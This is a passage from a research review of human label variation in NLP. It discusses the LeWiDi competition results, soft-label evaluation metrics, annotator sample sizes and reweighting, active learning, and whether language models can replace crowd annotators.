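On irony, the winning system's predicted shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, against 26 for the baseline. It got 28.9% of the individual labels wrong, against 31.6% for the baseline, and was the only system that did significantly better than the baseline on this measure. The system in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), from a team that included Plank, beat the baseline on the irony distributions but got 41.4% of the individual labels wrong.

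The improvements were much larger on paraphrase and NLI, where the same four people labelled every item. The three best systems for predicting individuals on those datasets also used the annotators' written explanations. The organisers suspect that individuals were so hard to predict on the irony data because it came from 506 annotators. The competition is therefore good evidence that a system can learn how a few well-documented people label, but only weak evidence that it can do so for a large group.

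Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a system works for new people. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will probably need systems that do.

Still, the top three systems in the overall ranking all predicted each annotator's labels first and then combined them into a distribution. This suggests that modelling individuals helps even when only the distribution matters, but the teams also used different models and training data, so the comparison isn't controlled.

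### Which scores do people agree with?

Researchers can also test metrics by asking people which predictions they prefer. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, did this with practising lawyers and descriptions of real legal problems. The lawyers first decided which areas of law applied to a problem. They then chose which of two distributions they thought was more accurate, one from human lawyers and one from a model, without being told which was which. They could also choose both or neither.

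The researchers checked which metrics gave better scores to the models that the lawyers chose more often. The correlation was 0.69 for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, and 0.61 for the researchers' own "soft micro F1", which measures how much the distributions overlap. It was 0.44 for ordinary F1, which ignores the spread of answers.

The abstract says the new metric correlates best with human preference, but in the reported results Jensen–Shannon divergence correlates better. The difference may mean little, since the comparison covers only about 25 combinations of model and training method on one dataset.

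For tasks with one label per person, the new metric equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance. It is easier to explain, as the share of the human distribution that the model got right, but it also rewards a model for ignoring small minorities when there are few annotators. The two metrics that did best with the lawyers rank the models differently on the electronics item. Model A has the better overlap, 0.84 to 0.78, while model B has the better Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.046 to 0.067 (lower is better).

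The results on training are clearer. Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets. Two of the simplest, training on each person's label as a separate example and training on the label distribution, usually did best on every metric. Both beat majority-vote training on most datasets, and they often matched or beat models trained directly on the metric used to score them. Plank asked for this kind of broad comparison in 2022, and the results support her claim that variation is useful for training.

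Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They report that training on distributions reduced KL divergence by 32% on average, but that figure looks too high, because their results show reductions of 32% for images, 16% for politeness and 13% for NLI, an average of about 20%. Training on distributions also had an advantage in their comparison because it directly minimises the measure they used for scoring. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* checks for this kind of advantage by training on 80 of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators and testing on the other 20, and its conclusions held.

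A project can use different metrics for different questions. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, sorted five questions about TikTok posts by how far annotators agreed. They scored models against the majority on the two questions with high agreement, such as whether a post is political, and against the label distribution on the other three. On these contested questions, the largest models were not always the closest to people. For whether a post is intolerant, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had a squared error of 0.17, against 0.31 for the 27-billion-parameter one. This approach fits Plank's view that a single truth makes sense where people highly agree. However, it sorts whole questions rather than individual posts, so a borderline post still gets a majority label if most other posts are clear.

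### Is the human distribution the right target?

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of one. This argument depends heavily on the disagreement being legitimate, because real label distributions also contain errors.

LeWiDi's NLI data consists of VariErr's 878 first-round labels, including the 129 that their own annotators later rejected. One of those was the "entailment" label on the Jesuit item. Under LeWiDi's rules, a model that correctly gave that label zero probability would lose 0.17 points on the item, a large penalty given that the winning system lost 0.233 on average. A model that predicted the mistake would score better. Perspectivist evaluation has the same problem, since it rewards a system for predicting an annotator's mistakes as well as their opinions.

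Testing only on the labels that annotators kept after review would help, but it would also remove any valid interpretations they gave up too easily. Researchers could report scores on both the original and the reviewed labels. A model that scores higher on the reviewed labels is probably closer to people's considered judgments.

Even a distribution without errors describes only the people who gave the labels. Baan and colleagues accept that one group's uncertainty is not correct for everyone, and that a single set of votes may hide subgroups with different views. A low distance between the model's distribution and the annotators' therefore shows that the model predicts those annotators well, but not that it should match them. For example, a model that perfectly matched a mostly non-Black pool of annotators would reproduce the pool's bias against African American English.

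Xu and colleagues propose two measures for language models that partly address this. Pluralism fidelity measures how closely a model's range of answers matches the range of human answers, using KL divergence or Wasserstein distance. This is soft-label evaluation applied to generated text, so it has the same problems with annotation errors and arbitrary pools of annotators. Minority regret measures how much worse the model serves a minority group than the best model for that group would. They offer both as ideas for future work and have not tested either.

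Pluralism fidelity and regret can favour different systems. Suppose that 80% of users want short answers and 20% want long ones. A chatbot that gives long answers at random 20% of the time has perfect pluralism fidelity, but each person who wants long answers gets one only 20% of the time. Their regret is 0.8, on a scale where 1 means never getting what they want. People who want short answers also get a long one 20% of the time. A chatbot that asked each user which they preferred and answered accordingly would reduce both groups' regret to zero.

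Minority regret is therefore closer to the moral concern in Xu and colleagues' paper, that systems should serve people with different values. It also reveals failures that an overall score can hide. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested a model that simulates survey answers and found an agreement score of 0.85 for the whole sample but 0.40 among conservatives, though the gap is uncertain because the subgroups were small.

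But minority regret is harder to measure, because researchers need to decide which groups count and what would serve each one best, and they need enough people from each group to find out. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that recording annotators' demographic details doesn't guarantee large enough samples for reliable results on smaller groups.

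## How many annotators are needed, and whose judgments count?

A score against a label distribution is only as good as the distribution itself, which depends on how many people labelled each item. Suppose a share p of some population would choose a label, and a project asks n people drawn at random from that population. The share it observes will typically miss p by

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The table gives this sampling error in percentage points for an evenly split item and for the 17% who chose "neutral" on the electronics item.

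| Annotators | Even split | Share of 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 19 |
| 10 | 16 | 12 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 |

With four annotators, the typical error in estimating the 17% share is larger than the share itself. Halving the error takes four times as many annotators, so precise estimates soon become expensive.

Annotation takes especially long when annotators also explain their labels. For VariErr, Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining 500 items and another 15 hours judging the explanations. That is about 164 hours in total, or roughly 20 minutes per item. At the same pace, 100 annotators would need more than eight hours combined per item, and the judging would take even longer because each annotator would have more explanations to read.

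### More annotators or more items?

Plank suggested in 2022 that richer labels might let researchers use fewer items, and called the balance between the two an open challenge. The best-known evidence for labelling more items instead comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) asked how to distribute a fixed number of ratings so that a repeated study would rank translation systems in the same order. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, with three people rating each document, and simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. One rating per item on twice as many documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings per item.

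Their raters often disagreed about single documents but agreed much better overall, because differences over individual documents largely cancelled out. For English to Chinese, the average correlation between two raters' rankings of the systems was 0.29 on a single document and 0.85 over all the documents they shared.

A short calculation shows why more items help in such cases. Suppose a project can afford B labels, gives k of them to each item, and wants to know the average share of people who choose some label across all items of that kind. If annotators answer independently, the variance of its estimate is

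(kτ² + σ²)/B

where τ² is how much the true share varies between items and σ² is the average variance of people's answers within an item. The variance grows with k, so one label per item is best. But a project with one label per item cannot see which items people disagree on, and that is the information Plank wants to keep.

Riley and colleagues' result therefore doesn't refute Plank's hypothesis. They wanted a stable ranking, and for that purpose differences between raters are noise. They warn that other kinds of evaluation may have different sources of noise. Their calculation also assumes that additional items cost nothing to obtain. Where suitable texts are scarce, as in a language with little written material, extra labels on each item seem a better use of the budget.

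*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* examines how many annotators are enough when the goal is for a model to learn the distribution of labels. The study trained models on ChaosNLI labels from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 people per item. With ten annotators, the improvement in KL divergence over majority labels was 87–95% of that with 100. Models needed about 20 to 50 annotators per item to learn which items people disagree on, as measured by the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the human labels.

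Label smoothing provides part of the benefit without extra annotation. It takes some probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the labels, by the same amount on every item. The best smoothed model had a KL divergence of 0.175, compared with 0.226 for majority labels and 0.136 for 100 annotators, so smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement. It did not improve the entropy correlation, which stayed at or below 0.49, compared with 0.64 for 100 annotators. Extra annotators therefore mainly help a project learn which items are contested.

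These thresholds come from one task with three labels, and the exact numbers are not expected to carry over to other tasks. The study also kept the number of training items fixed, so it shows how many annotators are enough for those items but doesn't test Plank's hypothesis, which is about whether to label fewer items with more annotators each.

### Choosing whom to ask next

Plank's group has tried to reduce the cost of annotation with active learning, in which a model chooses the items that people should label next. Most methods choose the items the model is least sure about. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), Gruber, Alber and colleagues, including Plank, point out that active learning usually assumes one true label per item and an annotator who always gives it. If people split evenly on an item, a good model should remain unsure however many labels it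 receives, so a method that treats all uncertainty as missing data will waste money on more labels for that item. They propose a framework in which the system chooses annotators as well as items, but they report no experiments.

Wang and Plank (2023) had already tested a version of this in *ACTOR*. Their model processes each text with one shared network and has a separate output for each annotator, so it can predict that one annotator will call a post hateful and another will not. They then add labels where the model's combined predictions are most uncertain. They tested this on two hate speech datasets, one with 1,120 tweets all labelled by the same six people and another with 27,665 posts each labelled by at least three of 18 people.

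Performance levelled off after the model had seen about 30% of the labels, which is why the paper claims a saving of up to 70% of the annotation budget. In the paper's example, the F1 score against the majority label was 52.3, compared with 55.8 for training on all the labels. The separate outputs were also much better than a single output at showing which posts people disagreed on.

Whether clever selection produced the saving is less clear. On the larger dataset, all the selection methods, including random choice, predicted the majority label about equally well. On the smaller one, random choice estimated disagreement slightly better than the recommended method. Much of the saving may therefore come from stopping early, which any project could do if it knew when to stop.

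One of their preliminary tests comes closer to testing Plank's hypothesis. With the same number of labels, asking every available annotator about fewer posts generally worked better than asking one random annotator about more posts. This supports her hypothesis, but only for this kind of model.

The experiment was also a simulation in which every label already existed. A real project would need the same annotators to stay available while the model selected among them. Wang and Plank leave open whether the model's estimates of disagreement would hold for a different group of people.

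### Can language models replace some of the annotators?

Another approach is to ask a few people and have a language model estimate what a crowd would say. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, another study from Plank's group, used 341 VariErr items with four explanations each. They gave a model each item and its explanations, asked it to choose a label, and recorded the probability it gave each option. They averaged over different orders of the options, because models tend to favour the first one, and compared the result with the labels from ChaosNLI's 100 annotators.

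They measured the gap with total variation distance, which is half the Manhattan distance and runs from 0 to 1. The four annotators' labels alone were 0.30 from the crowd's. Mixtral, an open model, improved from 0.34 to 0.24 when given the labels and explanations, while Llama 3 improved only from 0.28 to 0.27. The explanations alone brought Mixtral to 0.30, so more than half of its gain came from adding the labels.

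Mixtral's distributions were closer to the crowd's than Llama 3's were, but they were worse training data. A small classifier had an F1 score of 0.57 when trained on Mixtral's distributions, 0.59 when trained on the four annotators' labels, and 0.62 when trained on Llama 3's distributions. The researchers suggest that Llama 3 better preserved the differences between items.

In a follow-up, *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could write the explanations too. The table shows how far the results were from the crowd's judgments.

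| What the model received | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The item only | 0.284 | 0.289 |
| Human labels and human explanations | 0.269 | 0.223 |
| Human labels and model-written explanations | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| Model-written explanations, no human labels | 0.310 | 0.275 |

Model-written explanations worked as well as human ones when human labels guided their selection. Without those labels, Llama 3 did worse than with no explanations, and GPT-4o improved only slightly. The method can therefore save people the time of writing explanations, but they still have to label the items.

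More recent evidence also suggests that models need this human input. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label three sets of ChaosNLI items. They measured the squared error between the models' vote shares and the human distribution, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would have the same error on average. The 32 models together were worth 2.3 people on the MNLI items, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on a third task. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 people, because the models share many errors. Shared errors don't average out as more models are added, the way individual deviations do when more people from the same crowd are asked.

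Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found a similar weakness on 2,000 Reddit comments labelled for emotion. They asked four language models about each comment 40 times and checked whether the answers varied more on comments that divided people. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a small model trained on human labels. The language models did much better with emotions that people tend to name outright, such as gratitude, than with those a reader has to infer.

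Each comment had only three to five human labels, so the measure of human disagreement was noisy. That noise can't explain the whole gap, since the trained model was tested on the same data. The four models were small, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may do better. Neither 2026 study gave its models a few human labels per item, as Plank's group did, so the results are mainly evidence against removing human annotators altogether.

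### A bigger sample of the wrong people

The sampling formula holds only if annotators are a random sample of the people whose judgments matter. If they aren't, adding annotators only measures the wrong group more precisely. Suppose 30% of the public would call a post offensive, but only 15% of the people a project can recruit would. With four annotators, the typical error is 23 percentage points. With 100 it is still 15, and adding more from the same pool will not reduce it further. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that ChaosNLI's crowd is not necessarily the most representative target.

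In the ethics statement of her 2022 paper, Plank hoped that modelling variation would include groups that a majority view leaves out, but warned that amplifying some people's voices might harm others. She didn't explain in the paper how to decide whose voices to amplify.

Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They advise developers to define the target population, recruit by quota, use several channels to reach underrepresented groups, reweight the answers afterwards, and release each annotator's labels. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, first released only the average of its annotators' scores and later added the individual scores. Recruitment is harder to inspect because, according to an analysis Xu and colleagues cite, developers of major models have almost stopped reporting who their annotators are since 2022.

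Reweighting reduces precision. Suppose older people make up 40% of the target population but only 10 of 100 annotators. Each older annotator's label must then get a weight of four, and each younger annotator's a weight of two-thirds. The weighted sample is only about as precise as 50 people chosen at random. With four annotators per item drawn from the same pool, about two-thirds of the items would have no labels from older annotators to reweight. Quotas avoid this but make recruitment slower and more expensive. Xu and colleagues accept that pluralism takes more money and computation, but argue that it is worth it.

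Survey methods also don't determine whose judgments a dataset should represent. For a hate speech filter, the target population could be the platform's users, the wider public or the people the posts attack, and each choice could produce a different distribution of labels. In practice, the company that pays for the labels usually decides. Publishing the choice and the reasons for it would at least let others object.

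Individual labels also carry privacy risks, especially when a dataset includes personal details. The LeWiDi release of VariErr gives the gender, age, nationality and education of its four annotators. Someone who knew the students and the first author could probably work out who gave which label. That matters little for sentences about newspaper prices, but the same practice could expose annotators' views on religion or immigration. Plank asked for background details only where researchers can release them responsibly. Leaving them out protects annotators but prevents others from checking or correcting the balance of the sample.

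### Do demographics explain labels?

Quotas and reweighting by age or ethnicity help only if those characteristics are related to how people label. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) conclude that this relationship depends on the task. Political and racial attitudes correlate with judgments of toxicity, but demographics don't consistently explain labels for sentiment or NLI. One study they cite found that moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. They also warn against assuming that a group's average predicts how each member will label (the ecological fallacy).

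The 2025 LeWiDi competition gave mixed results on whether annotators' demographic details help. The winning system, Opt-ICL, received these details along with examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the examples produced large gains and the demographics almost none. The McMaster team's system did benefit from demographics, mostly nationality and ethnicity. It used a smaller model trained on the competition data and finished fourth in both rankings.

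These results are compatible if demographics are a weak substitute for knowing how a person labels. Once a system has someone's past labels, their age and nationality add little. For a person with no past labels, demographics may be all a system has, but the competition's test data included no such people.

The data also limit what the comparison can show. The sarcasm dataset, for example, recorded only age and gender, and some entries were missing. Moral or political views might have helped more, but collecting them would increase the privacy risk.

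### Annotators who disagree with the rest

Even a well-chosen sample of annotators doesn't guarantee that a model will represent everyone in it equally well. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods for predicting individual annotators' labels on 46 English datasets. The methods were less accurate for annotators whose labels more often differed from other people's labels for the same text. For an annotator who dissented one standard deviation more than average, the mean squared error was 0.025 higher, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

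The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference. This surprising result suggests that collecting more labels from dissenters may not be enough to represent them better. But the study is correlational, and the researchers did not test the effect of adding or removing anyone's labels.

Some researchers suggest that dataset creators who want high model performance should focus on guidelines that increase agreement between annotators. This could be counterproductive for Plank's purposes, because stricter guidelines might improve the average score by removing the minority views she wants models to learn.

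Carelessness is another, less troubling possible explanation for the result. Someone who clicks at random will often disagree with others and be hard to predict, so the measure cannot separate unpopular opinions from carelessness. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on earlier screening of the original datasets to remove invalid labels. Even ordinary annotators are not fully consistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four tasks in which people gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time.

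In his 2024 criticism of perspectivism, Valette argues that poor working conditions produce some of the variation in labels. Xu and Jurgens cite him to support the view that detailed label schemes may inflate disagreement when such conditions make annotators less consistent. Researchers who pay for more annotators by cutting wages or rushing the work could therefore record more variation but learn less about people's views. They could check for this by showing annotators some items twice and comparing their consistency early and late in a session.
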